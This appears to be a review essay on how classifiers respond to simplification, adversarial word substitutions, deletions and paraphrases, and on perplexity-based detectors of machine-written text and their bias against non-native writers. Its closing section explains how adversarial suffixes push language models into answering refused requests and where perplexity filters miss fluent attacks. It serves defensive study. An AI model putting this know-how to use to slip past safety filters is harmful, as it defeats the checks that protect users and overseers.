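Anschütz and colleagues describe the result as an attack with a success rate of up to 50%. This overstates it, because an attack's success rate is calculated only on texts that the classifier originally labelled correctly, and the team had no correct labels for these sentences.

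They also gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the first 1,000 Newsela samples at each level, with one worked example in the prompt. It changed its fake-news label much less often than the dedicated classifier. It was only slightly more consistent than the small models on topic and sentiment. On emotion, it was about as inconsistent as they were when the simplification was strong.

### What the changes depend on

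Stronger simplification usually means more editing, so the amount of editing might explain the trend. Anschütz and colleagues measured editing as the Levenshtein distance (the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other) divided by the length of the original. Its Spearman correlation with the number of classifiers that changed their label per sentence was 0.34 for English and Italian and 0.35 for German, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. Pairs on which no classifier changed its label had the smallest distances, but from two classifiers upward, the average distance stayed level or fell as more of them changed their label.

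They conclude that the choice of words and the type of edit matter more than the amount. They may be right, but a weak correlation with character counts is little evidence for this. Adding a long explanation of a technical term changes the character count a lot without changing the meaning, while deleting "not" reverses the meaning by removing only four characters, counting the space.

Some of the changes are between neighbouring labels. The English sentiment classifier awards one to five stars, and ignoring one-star changes lowered the rate of changed predictions by more than 20 percentage points. For emotion, merging anger, disgust, fear, sadness and surprise into one negative class lowered the rate by only five points. Most of the emotion changes were therefore probably between negative, neutral and joyful, which differ more clearly than neighbouring star ratings.

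The same paper suggests that the number of labels and the classifier's accuracy have little effect on how often predictions change, because the Italian topic classifier, with ten classes and 57% accuracy, changed only about 10% of its labels, while the English one, with four classes and 94% accuracy, changed more than 30%. But the two tests also differ in language, corpus and kind of editing. Many of the Italian pairs come from small edits in Wikipedia's history, whereas Newsela's experts changed the text much more. Merging the labels on a fixed set of sentences is the better test, and there the number of labels did matter.

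Simpitiki, one of the Italian corpora, records how each of its 1,163 sentences was edited. Word-level edits insert, delete or replace single words, while phrase-level edits work on whole phrases, for example by splitting a sentence or turning an active verb into a passive one. Word-level edits changed at least as many labels as phrase-level edits, although Anschütz and colleagues had expected phrase-level edits to change more because they alter more of the sentence. Replacing a word changed more labels than inserting or deleting one. Reordering the information changed almost 20% of the topic labels, while merging two sentences never changed a topic or sentiment label.

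This is the study's only direct comparison of lexical and structural edits, and it covers one corpus in one language. Dividing 1,163 sentences among many operations leaves small groups. Editors also chose the operation to suit the sentence, so the sentences they split probably differed from those in which they replaced a word. The result is good evidence that a classifier's prediction can change even when the sentence structure stays the same, but it does not establish a ranking of edits.

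Simplifiers often remove or generalise names, so the team replaced every name in both versions with the placeholder "NAME". On Newsela, this lowered the change rates for fake news and emotion but raised the rate for topic, perhaps because a sentence without names gives fewer hints about its subject.

### Changes that may be correct

If both versions of a sentence deserve the same label, a classifier can give them different labels only by getting at least one wrong. With an error rate of $e_{\text{orig}}$ on the originals and $e_{\text{simp}}$ on the simplified versions, it follows that

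$$\text{prediction change rate}\;\le\; e_{\text{orig}}+e_{\text{simp}}$$

The English topic classifier has an error rate of 6% on its own benchmark. If it did equally well on Newsela, and both versions of each sentence had the same correct label, its prediction could change for at most 12% of the pairs. It changed for more than 30%. So either the classifier is wrong on more than 15% of these sentences, averaged over the two versions, or the correct label changed in many pairs. Both are plausible. It is often impossible to tell from a single sentence whether a news article is about business or world affairs, and a small edit to such a sentence may change the classifier's prediction.

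The upper bound on how many prediction changes ordinary errors could explain is too high to be useful for the English sentiment classifier. Its benchmark accuracy is 67%, so ordinary errors alone could account for a change rate of up to 66%.

Strong simplification removes content, including some that determines the label. Suppose an editor shortens "The council closed the library, to the fury of residents" to "The council closed the library". An emotion classifier that changes its label from anger to neutral is right both times. Anschütz and colleagues note that earlier work found factual errors even in human-curated English simplifications, which could explain why the English classifiers changed their labels most. They did not ask anyone to label the simplified sentences. Labels from readers who saw only one version of each pair could have separated the classifiers' errors from their correct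 responses. Without those labels, the 20% and 50% figures are upper limits on linguistic sensitivity in these corpora.

The experiment also does not isolate readability, because the levels of simplification combine shorter sentences, more common words, lost detail and added explanations. Anschütz and colleagues suspect that the models' pretraining data contained too little plain language, which would make simple text unfamiliar to them, but they did not test this by training a model on more plain language.

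Results from an adversarial attack make readability look less likely as a general cause of changed predictions. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) ran TextFooler on a BERT model that guesses the gender of customer reviewers, and accuracy fell from 81.9% to 8.8%. In 1,800 of the successfully altered reviews, the mean Flesch score dropped from 50.9 to 46.8, so the average text became slightly harder to read. Labels also change under simplification, which is meant to make text easier.

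The Flesch score fell in only 56% of the altered reviews, by 9.5 points on average. In the other 44% it stayed the same or rose, and the overall mean implies an average gain of about 2.6 points in that group. All of the altered reviews had fooled the classifier, so edits could do this without reducing readability.

### Whether word substitutions keep the meaning

Attack programs are supposed to change a text's words but keep its meaning. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked the replacement words in 4,140 news texts that an attack called PWWS had altered until a BERT topic classifier mislabelled them. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, a dictionary database that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but it ignores which sense the text uses. For example, WordNet lists both "commend" and "urge" as synonyms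 of "recommend", but only "commend" fits in "I highly recommend it".

Only about 20% of the 26,600 replacements were synonyms for the sense the original word had in its sentence, and 75% belonged to a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, which often break the grammar. A program rather than a person identified the senses, and WordNet's distinctions between them are very fine, so readers would probably not notice some of the 75%, but a large share of the replacements were still not synonyms in context.

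Attacks use filters to catch bad replacements, but Chiang and Lee found that the filters miss many of them. One common filter turns the original and altered sentences into vectors and requires a minimum similarity between them, often around 0.85 or lower. Sentences with words replaced by antonyms scored almost as high as those with proper synonyms. Swapping up to ten words for random common ones still left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or more. A grammar checker did little better, reporting about one error in sentences with an average of 4.4 deliberately broken verbs.

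A clumsy sentence can still be clearly favourable, so an edit that makes a text read badly may not change the label readers would choose. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge film and service reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. Participants gave the expected label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. The paper reports that people would label 28% of the altered texts differently, but participants also disagreed with the expected label on 11% of the originals, so the alterations account for about 17 percentage points.

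On this measure, TextFooler scored 85.9%, not significantly below the original texts, while BAE and CLARE, two attacks that take their replacements from a masked language model, scored 55.4%, barely above chance. When BAE or CLARE turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, the classifier should change its label.

Edits that leave the label correct can still change the meaning. Readers rated how well TextFooler preserved the original meaning at 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4, where 2 means "somehow" and 3 "almost". Tonni and colleagues asked readers to rate how close each customer review was to its TextFooler version. Only about 10% of the pairs received the best rating, "very close", and about 25% received one of the two worst. In one review, which mentioned gear imported from "the us and china", TextFooler changed "china" to "porcelain". The label is still correct because it is the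 author's gender, and labels of that kind stay correct even when an edit turns the text into nonsense.

Readability scores do not identify the bad edits either. Tonni and colleagues took the 449 pairs that had received either of the two worst ratings and ran the attack again without letting it change names, use the wrong grammatical form or insert foreign words. Readers rated 247 of the new versions closer to the original than the old ones. Of these, 135 had been harder to read than the original before the new constraints and 116 still were, so closeness improved much more than the Flesch score did. Part of the improvement may be chance, because most texts had only one rating, and texts chosen for their bad ratings tend to do better when rated again.

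An attack's search favours invalid edits, because a replacement that reverses the meaning is especially likely to change the label. Simplification does not select edits this way, but it changes the text much more. Both kinds of evidence still point to some real sensitivity in classifiers once one discounts the invalid pairs.

### Changing a single word

Replacing one word is the smallest lexical edit, and because the rest of the sentence stays the same, a change in the prediction can be traced to that word. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) found that many successful attacks change only one word. On a set of film reviews, this was true of 49% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 66% of CLARE's.

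They then measured how often each word in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 could change a label. For about 1,000 correctly classified sentences from each of two datasets, they tried every word in every position. The share of sentences in which a word changes the label from at least one position is that word's flip capability:

$$\kappa(w)=\frac{\text{sentences whose label } w \text{ can change}}{\text{all correctly classified sentences}}$$

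On average, a word in the vocabulary could change the label of 9.1% of news items and 16.2% of film reviews, a share denoted $\kappa$. About 95% of words could change the label of at least 6.5% of the news items and 12.4% of the reviews. The top 0.1%, about thirty words, could change as many as 38.7% and 49.4%, respectively.

These numbers are large partly because each word is tried about 43 times in a news item of average length. The count also includes edits that change the meaning, so replacing "wonderful" with "terrible" is a success even though the review should now have the other label.

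In their attack, Xu and colleagues used only the fifty words with the highest $\kappa$, accepted a new sentence only if its vector similarity to the original exceeded 0.8, and preferred sentences whose perplexity had risen little. Changing one word was enough to change BERT's prediction for 82.7% of news items, 93.5% of film reviews, 82.1% of a second set of film reviews and 92.1% of texts in a hate-speech dataset.

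The similarity requirement is weak protection against bad edits, since Chiang and Lee found that sentences with several random words in them still scored about 0.80. The human check is better evidence. Annotators judged that 87% of the altered news items and 93% of the altered reviews kept their original label, compared with 80% and 69% for TextFooler. If those shares hold for all the successes, valid single-word changes fooled the classifier on roughly 72% of the news items and 87% of the reviews, so bad edits explain only a small part of the attack's success.

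Inserting "online" repeatedly made the classifier label business news as technology news. The word is presumably more common in technology stories, so it works as a shortcut, like "nobody" in entailment data. Xu and colleagues retrained BERT with altered sentences that kept their original labels, including some with inserted words typical of another class. The attack's success rate fell from 82.7% to 33.7% on news, but only from 82.1% to 68.8% on the second set of film reviews. Accuracy on ordinary text barely changed. Changing the training data can therefore reduce the sensitivity, but because the retraining combined several kinds of altered sentence, it is unclear how much of the sensitivity came from associations between single words and labels.

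### Deleted words in speech transcripts

Noise can alter text accidentally. Speech recognition drops words, for example, and some medical classifiers work from transcripts. In *Lexical Features Are More Vulnerable, Syntactic Features Have More Predictive Power*, Novikova, Balagopalan and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease from people's descriptions of a picture. They also used 500 film reviews and speech from people with aphasia, a language disorder.

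These classifiers do not read the words directly. They receive a list of measurements computed from each text. Lexical features describe the vocabulary, such as the share of words that occur only once or how predictable each word is from the two before it. Syntactic features describe the structure, such as the number of clauses per sentence. The team deleted 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the words at random and recorded how far each group of features moved, in standard deviations of the original texts. They then fitted the resulting change in classification performance ($\Delta F_1$, where $F_1$ combines missed cases and false alarms) as a weighted sum of the two movements:

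$$\Delta F_1=\alpha\,Z_{\text{syntactic}}+\beta\,Z_{\text{lexical}}$$

The last column gives the range of $\alpha/\beta$ over four types of classifier.

| Texts | Lexical shift, 20% → 80% deleted | Syntactic shift, 20% → 80% deleted | Syntactic weight ÷ lexical weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia transcripts | 0.35 → 1.85 | 0.30 → 1.31 | 1.80–1.98 |
| Aphasia transcripts | 0.10 → 0.93 | 0.15 → 0.51 | 2.17–2.44 |
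| Film reviews | 0.29 → 1.61 | 0.13 → 0.31 | 3.74–7.15 |

Lexical features mostly changed more than syntactic ones, except in the aphasia transcripts with few deletions. Syntactic features had the larger weight throughout. The weight measures the effect per unit of change, so a feature that changes little can still matter a great deal if the classifier responds strongly to it.

A feature group's total effect is its weight multiplied by how far it moves. With 80% of the words removed, syntactic features did not clearly dominate lexical ones by this measure, and the two groups were closer than their weights alone suggest. In the dementia transcripts, the syntactic features had 1.8 to 2 times the weight of the lexical ones but moved 0.71 times as far, so their effect was about 1.3 to 1.4 times as large. For film reviews, the ratio was between 0.7 and 1.4, depending on the classifier.

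The weights are also uncertain. Novikova and colleagues estimated two of them from only four levels of deletion, and both groups of features shift more as more words are deleted. Because the shifts increase together, the regression has little information to separate their effects.

Their worked examples illustrate the pattern but don't prove it. In one transcript, deleting 20% of the words halved a lexical measure of unpredictability, and the speaker was still classified as healthy. In another, the same amount of deletion raised the number of clauses per sentence only from 1.10 to 1.22, and the label changed to Alzheimer's disease. But all the other features also changed in both transcripts, so the clause count may not have caused the error. Missing words and broken sentences can also be signs of illness, so there is some justification for a classifier being sensitive to them, even when a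 machine introduced them.

None of this contradicts the Italian result on word-level and phrase-level edits, because Anschütz and colleagues sorted edits by what the editor did, while Novikova and colleagues sorted features by what they measure. Deleting a word is a lexical edit, but if the word is a verb, the deletion can also remove a clause and so affect the classifier through syntactic features.

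### Language models as classifiers

GPT-3.5 is the only large language model among these classifiers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested newer models with paraphrases or altered prompts, but none varied readability on its own.

Answering multiple-choice questions resembles classification because the model chooses from a fixed set of answers. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared accuracy on original and paraphrased questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Of 34 models, 28 did worse on the paraphrases, five did about as well and one improved. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 to 10 percentage points on paraphrased science questions. Besides sensitivity to wording, memorisation could explain why nearly all the changes were losses, since the models may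 have seen the original wording of these public questions in training.

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) measured both accuracy and the share of labels that changed on three health tasks. With the more damaging of two types of prompt change, Llama 3.1-8B changed 5% to 11% of its labels, depending on the task, and Mistral-7B changed 15% to 38%. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed about 19.5%, but their accuracy fell by only 6 and 8 points, so accuracy alone would have missed more than half of their changes. These are small models, and the rates may not hold for the largest ones.

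Companies also use language models as guard models, classifiers that decide whether a text is safe. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measured how often six of them changed their verdict on a paraphrase. The models changed their label in fewer than 1% of cases when they had been confident that a text was safe, but in 36% to 75% of cases when they had been confident that it was unsafe. The paper counts borderline scores separately, so scores near the threshold cannot explain those changes. However, rates such as 50%, 60% and 75% look like fractions of small numbers, so there may have been few texts in the "unsafe" group. If most of the texts were harmless, many of the confident "unsafe" verdicts were mistakes that the paraphrase corrected.

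*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. The original model was 78.7% accurate, but paraphrasing the questions changed 74% of its predictions. Additional training reduced the rate to 13%, or 114 of 861. Faulty rewording explains few of these remaining changes, since only ten of the 114 involved paraphrases that altered the clinical question or reversed its sense. Changes were much more likely when the model's first answer had been uncertain.

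## Detectors that decide by perplexity: machine-written text and adversarial inputs

Some classifiers compute perplexity and base their decisions on it. Some detectors of machine-written text treat low perplexity as a sign that a language model wrote the text, while some security filters reject inputs with high perplexity as likely attacks. In both cases, rewording a text can change the decision even though its origin and purpose stay the same. Topic and sentiment classifiers do not compute perplexity, so researchers can only infer whether fluency affects their decisions.

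### Why machine-written text tends to have low perplexity

A language model generates text by computing a probability for every possible next token and picking one, usually favoring likely ones. Its output therefore consists mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability, which gives the text low perplexity under that model. People more often choose words to which the model assigns low probability. Because language models learn from similar text, one model's output usually has low perplexity under other models too.

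That overlap is useful because many commercial models do not let outsiders compute perplexity. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of essays by much newer models, including GPT-5. The essays responded to two questions from the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. For each of the newer models, Hao trained a detector on the perplexity of the whole essay and on how perplexity varied between its sentences. Each detector did very well on essays by the model whose writing it had been trained on.

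Hao reports the results as AUC, the area under the ROC curve. For a detector of machine-written text, this is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. It is 1 if the detector ranks every machine-written text above every human-written one, and 0.5 if it ranks them at random. AUC does not depend on a cut-off, so a detector with an AUC of 1 can still make many errors if its cut-off is badly chosen.

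No single perplexity cut-off suits every kind of text. In the training corpus of Al Ali and colleagues, the average entropies of 2.14 for machine-written and 3.30 for human-written Czech correspond to perplexities of 8.5 and 27. (These are geometric means, which are lower than ordinary averages.) If entropies are roughly normally distributed, as they were in this corpus, a detector with a cut-off halfway between the two entropies, at a perplexity of about 15, would wrongly flag about 2% of the human texts. However, thesis abstracts published before ChatGPT have an average perplexity of only 10.4, and the same cut-off would flag about 85% of them.

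Standardised tests avoid much of this problem. As Hao points out, the questions are fixed and the testing company has many human-written answers, so it can set a cut-off for the kind of text it will receive. A detector on the open web has to classify text of every genre.

Many detectors never compute perplexity. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model such as RoBERTa on examples of human and machine text, which learns its own way of telling them apart. According to Hao, such detectors are usually slightly more accurate than those built on explicit features, but their decisions are harder to explain and they may do much worse on new questions, genres or models. Their scores may still correlate with perplexity.

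### The 2023 study of non-native writers

A detector that flags predictable text may also flag text by people who write with a small vocabulary. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors available in March 2023, including GPTZero and Originality.AI. The test used 91 essays written for the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), taken from a Chinese education forum, and, for comparison, 88 essays by American eighth-graders from a public dataset. People wrote all the essays, so every essay labelled as machine-written was a false positive.

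The seven detectors had an average false-positive rate of 61.2% on the TOEFL essays and 5.2% on the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. If the detectors had made their errors independently, all seven would have agreed on about three essays at most, so they were probably responding to some of the same features. Most of them used GPT-2 as their underlying model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent detectors would be.

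The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the other 73. Liang and colleagues took this as a sign that the detectors penalise writers with a limited range of expression. To test this, they asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays a native speaker's vocabulary. Perplexity rose, and the average false-positive rate fell from 61.2% to 11.8%. When they had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays to resemble a non-native speaker's, perplexity fell and the share of essays flagged rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

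The second half of this experiment is weaker than it looks, because the American essays were partly machine-written after ChatGPT rewrote them, so a detector that flagged them was not clearly wrong. The TOEFL result does not have this weakness, because the detectors flagged far fewer of those essays after ChatGPT rewrote them, even though the rewriting should have made them look more machine-written. That is good evidence that word choice affected the decisions, but it is less clear that perplexity was the reason, since the rewriting could also have changed word length, repetition and grammar.

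Liang and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline was before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity (p = 0.035). This is weak evidence, because the paper describes its tests as one-sided and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. An author's country is also a poor guide to their first language.

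The two groups of essays differ in more than the writers' first language. Eighth-graders are about 13 or 14, whereas people usually take TOEFL to apply to a university. The essays also answered different questions under different conditions. The forum essays may have been unusually polished, or used phrases that students learn for the test. Any of these differences could lower perplexity. Liang and colleagues call their work a pilot study and acknowledge that the samples are small.

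### Replies with larger and better-matched samples

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports Turnitin's reply that its own detector showed a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, which are shorter than the minimum Turnitin recommends. A length effect is plausible, since perplexity is less stable on short texts. But Turnitin sells the detector and so has an interest in the answer, and Liang and colleagues did not include it among the seven they tested.

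A better-matched comparison came from ETS, which runs both TOEFL and the GRE. In *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment* (2024), Jiang and three colleagues trained detectors on GRE essays and compared their errors on native and non-native speakers. Using writers who had all taken the same test removed most of the differences in age, task and source. The detectors were close to 100% accurate, and the study found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. But a detector that makes almost no errors cannot make many more for one group than another. The study therefore shows that a detector can avoid the bias when its developers have suitable training data. It does not show how general-purpose detectors treat the same writers.

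In the largest test, *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (2025), Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues ran 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by students classed as English-language learners. They criticise the 2023 study for its small sample and for not naming its detectors, though it lists all seven.

For each detector, Stowe and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted its errors from the writer's gender, race, economic status and English-learner status, controlling for essay length and perplexity. Being an English learner made a false positive significantly more likely for ten detectors and significantly less likely for two. The effect was not significant for the other four.

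With so many essays, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant, so the study also estimated how much each characteristic contributed to the regression's predictions. English-learner status contributed more than 5% for four of the ten detectors. On a separate set of human and machine essays, those four had AUCs of 0.26, 0.48, 0.67 and 0.81. English-learner status contributed less than 1% for the three most accurate detectors, which had AUCs above 0.9. The worst bias was therefore mostly in detectors that were too inaccurate to use on student essays.

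If a detector flags learners because their essays have low perplexity, controlling for perplexity removes that effect from the estimate. The regression can therefore show bias that perplexity does not explain, but it cannot test Liang and colleagues' explanation. The unadjusted scores are more useful for testing it. Learners' essays had a more machine-like average score on 12 of the 16 detectors, but the difference exceeded 0.05 on only three.

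Other results are hard to explain by limited vocabulary alone. Most detectors were less likely to flag essays by economically disadvantaged students. Among English learners, they were more likely to flag essays by non-White students than by White ones. Detectors therefore flag different groups of non-native writers at different rates, and a result for Chinese TOEFL candidates may not apply to other non-native writers.

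### Czech essays, where the difference reverses

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech. They took 450 essays by learners who had studied the language for at least two years and matched them by length to 450 essays by native schoolchildren. They also compared 29 essays by proficient learners with 29 by native pupils aged 16 to 18, and measured the English essays from the 2023 study with the same small Llama model. They used the first 50 tokens of each text only as context, which makes the measurements more stable.

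| Essays compared | Non-native: entropy | Non-native: perplexity | Native: entropy | Native: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech learners / schoolchildren | 3.48 | 32.5 | 3.19 | 24.3 |
| Proficient Czech learners / pupils aged 16–18 | 2.97 | 19.5 | 2.85 | 17.3 |
| English TOEFL / US eighth grade | 2.50 | 12.2 | 2.99 | 19.9 |

Perplexity is about a third higher in the non-native Czech essays than in the native ones, and about 40% lower in the TOEFL essays than in the American ones. The difference between the larger Czech groups is highly significant, but the one between the two groups of 29 is not. Perplexities should be compared only within a row, because the model splits Czech and English words differently.

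In Czech, learners' mistakes apparently raise perplexity more than their limited vocabulary lowers it. Al Ali and colleagues examined individual tokens to see how errors raise perplexity. When the model splits a correctly spelled word into several pieces, the first piece is often hard to predict, but the rest are easy to predict from it. In a misspelled word, the later pieces are improbable too, so a single error can add several surprising tokens. Learners of Czech have many chances to make such errors because its nouns, adjectives and verbs take many endings. English has few endings, so vocabulary may matter more there.

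The results for proficient learners fit this account. Their essays had significantly lower entropy than those of the other learners, presumably because they contained fewer mistakes. By the same reasoning, writers who make few errors but still use a plain vocabulary are the most likely to produce text with very low perplexity, and the TOEFL candidates may have been such writers. The difference between the two studies might come from the writers' proficiency as much as from the language, and neither study can separate these causes.

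The Czech comparison also shares a weakness with the 2023 study, because its native writers were children and many of its learners were probably adults. Matching the essays by length does not remove this age difference. Nearly 60% of the proficient learners were native speakers of Russian, which is related to Czech, so they may have found the endings easier than most learners would.

The table can also be used to estimate roughly how much of the 2023 result perplexity could explain. If entropies are normally distributed within each English group, a cut-off that flagged 5% of the American essays would flag about 27% of the TOEFL essays, but the seven detectors flagged 61%. Either GPT-2 separates the two groups much better than the Llama model does, or the detectors also responded to something other than perplexity.

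### Detectors that may work without perplexity

Al Ali and colleagues then tested three types of detector for bias. The simplest was a naive Bayes classifier, which considers only how often each word occurs. The second was RobeCzech, a Czech model similar to RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned on human texts and texts by GPT-4o. The third was Plagramme, a commercial product whose workings are secret. They tested it on at most 100 texts from each group. The table gives the share of human texts each detector flagged.

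| Human-written texts | Perplexity | Naive Bayes | RobeCzech | RobeCzech trained with noise | Plagramme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 32.5 | 8.7% | 47.6% | 32.6% | 2.0% |
| Native schoolchildren | 24.3 | 6.2% | 28.4% | 37.7% | 1.0% |
| Proficient learners | 19.5 | 24.1% | 89.7% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| Native pupils aged 16–18 | 17.3 | 24.1% | 62.1% | 66.2% | 3.5% |
| Thesis abstracts, 2020–2021 | 10.4 | 80.2% | 66.2% | 35.0% | 4.0% |

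Non-breaking spaces in native children's essays made RobeCzech seem biased against learners. These characters look like ordinary spaces but have a different code. The false-positive rate was 47.6% for learners and 28.4% for the children, but replacing the non-breaking spaces raised the children's rate to 57.6%. None of the training texts contained these characters, so RobeCzech had not memorised them as a sign of human writing. Al Ali and colleagues suspect it had learned that rare tokens in general indicate a human author.

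Al Ali and colleagues retrained RobeCzech with random characters and irregular spacing added to the texts. It then flagged native children slightly but significantly more often than learners. It also flagged proficient learners more often than older native pupils, but that difference was not significant. Naive Bayes and Plagramme showed no significant difference in either comparison. Al Ali and colleagues conclude that none of the detectors was systematically biased against non-native speakers of Czech. However, each of the proficient groups had only 29 texts, so the study could easily have missed a moderate bias.

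The naive Bayes column shows why comparing groups can be misleading. Naive Bayes ignores word order and does not compute the probability of a word in context, yet its false-positive rates are highest for the three groups with the lowest perplexity. Its errors on abstracts more likely come from vocabulary that is common in academic writing and in GPT-4o's output but rare in the newspapers, magazines and books that supplied its human examples.

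To test directly for a link with perplexity, Al Ali and colleagues correlated each detector's scores with entropy within each class, for each dataset. The average correlations were negative, as expected if low entropy makes a text look machine-written, but no stronger than −0.2. At −0.2, a linear relationship with entropy accounts for about 4% of the variation in a detector's scores. The researchers infer that the detectors do not depend much on perplexity.

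The inference is reasonable for naive Bayes, but weaker for Plagramme. Plagramme was almost always right about human texts, so its scores for them were probably mostly low and close together, which would keep them from correlating strongly with anything. The correlations were stronger on texts written by Llama. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that the detectors fell back on simpler word-based features for these texts because they did not find the patterns typical of GPT models. Alternatively, the detectors may have been less certain about these texts (Plagramme missed 35% of them), so their scores varied more and a correlation was easier to see.

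The claim that modern detectors work well without perplexity therefore depends mainly on Plagramme. Naive Bayes and RobeCzech were about 99% accurate on texts like those in their training data but did poorly on other kinds of text, as the false-positive rates in the table show. A causal estimate like those researchers have made for search rankers would be stronger evidence.

Plagramme also accepts English, so Al Ali and colleagues ran it on the essays from the 2023 study. It flagged none of the American essays and 23.1% of the TOEFL essays, compared with 48% of the TOEFL essays for the best of the original seven detectors. This suggests progress, although the essays have been public since 2023 and a company could have used them to train or adjust its product. Perplexity does not seem to explain the large difference that remains between the groups, since Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation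 with entropy on these essays.

### Lexical diversity as a rival explanation

Detectors might instead respond to how varied the vocabulary is. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) studied a RoBERTa detector trained on texts including Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts and scientific abstracts. They measured lexical diversity as the number of different verbs in a text divided by its total number of verbs. Human texts averaged 0.57 and machine texts 0.76.

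Creanga and Dinu also compared the perplexity and compressibility of 200 texts. Machine texts had lower perplexity under GPT-2 (30.2, compared with 40.0 for human texts) but were harder to compress with gzip, which shortens files by replacing repeated strings. Gzip reduced machine texts to 58.7% of their original size and human texts to 54.1%. Creanga and Dinu suggest that language models choose a likely word at each step but draw on a wider vocabulary than people do. A text can therefore be predictable to a language model and still contain little repetition.

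They conclude that the detector's scores closely follow lexical diversity, although they allow that related features may play a part. If so, the detector should wrongly flag people who write with a rich vocabulary, whereas the 2023 study by Liang and colleagues suggests that a limited vocabulary makes human writing look machine-written. In that study, false positives fell sharply when the TOEFL essays' vocabulary was made more varied. High lexical diversity is therefore unlikely to explain the false positives, at least for the detectors of 2023.

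The evidence for the newer detector is also mixed. Longer texts repeat more verbs, so the ratio of different verbs to all verbs tends to fall with length. The human texts contained 62 verbs on average and the machine texts 50, which could account for some of the difference in diversity. Gzip also compresses shorter texts less effectively because they contain fewer repetitions.

Creanga and Dinu had another model explain 100 topics in three styles: for a five-year-old, neutral, and at PhD level. Verb diversity was 0.76, 0.82 and 0.95 respectively, but the detector's average score was 0.989 for the simplest texts and 1.000 for the other two styles. These scores are so close to the maximum that it is hard to tell whether they depended on verb diversity. The human texts are also a problem, because their average score was 0.76 even though their verb diversity was low.

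At its default cut-off, the detector labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written. Creanga and Dinu attribute this to the abstracts' formal style. Their explanation fits the Czech results, where naive Bayes flagged 80% of thesis abstracts. But Creanga and Dinu also report an AUC of 1.000 for scientific abstracts, which means the detector ranked nearly all the machine-written abstracts above the human-written ones. Some cut-off should therefore separate the two groups almost perfectly, yet the paper reports that no single cut-off worked well. These two results are hard to reconcile unless they come from different samples. Lexical diversity remains a plausible alternative to perplexity as an explanation for the detector's decisions, but an experiment would have to vary it in texts of equal length to show that the detector uses it.

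### Filters that reject high perplexity

Security filters flag text with high perplexity, whereas detectors of machine-written text flag low perplexity. Some attacks on language models add a string of text to a request to make the model answer something it should refuse. Early versions of these strings often looked like random words and punctuation, which have very high perplexity, so a filter can reject inputs whose perplexity is above a set limit.

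Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, point out that ordinary prompts can also have high perplexity when they are noisy or mix several languages. To test how well filters handle this, they collected 1,012 adversarial prompts and selected 1,012 harmless ones whose perplexities matched those of the more fluent attacks. They ran the test on six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

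The perplexity of the whole prompt did not separate attacks from harmless prompts (AUCs between 0.46 and 0.51), largely because the researchers had chosen harmless prompts with similar perplexities. A filter might do better on everyday traffic, where prompts are not matched this way. Matching the prompts lets the researchers test whether anything other than overall perplexity distinguishes an attack.

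Measuring perplexity in short stretches worked much better. The best window length for each model, between 1 and 15 tokens, gave AUCs from 0.77 to 0.91. A whole-prompt average can hide a short burst of surprising text. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with an average negative log-probability of 3, followed by 20 strange ones with an average of 6. The strange tokens have a perplexity of 403 on their own, but the overall average is only 3.3, so they raise the prompt's perplexity from 20 to just 27.

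Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose a method that does not need a fixed window. At each token, it measures how uncertain the model is about the next token and compares this with the model's usual uncertainty on the system prompt, the fixed instructions that precede every request. It adds up the differences and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. The total cannot fall below zero, so stretches of low uncertainty cannot offset a later rise. The method reached AUCs from 0.82 to 0.91. It did better than the best window on four models, about equally well on one and worse on one.

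Their method uses the model's uncertainty before each token, whereas perplexity measures surprise at the token that follows. That choice does not explain the method's success, because the same running total applied to surprise gave an AUC of 0.92 on one model, compared with 0.88 for uncertainty. Single-token windows gave 0.78 and 0.71, respectively. The per-token surprise values behind perplexity therefore carry information about attacks, but averaging them over the whole prompt discards much of it.

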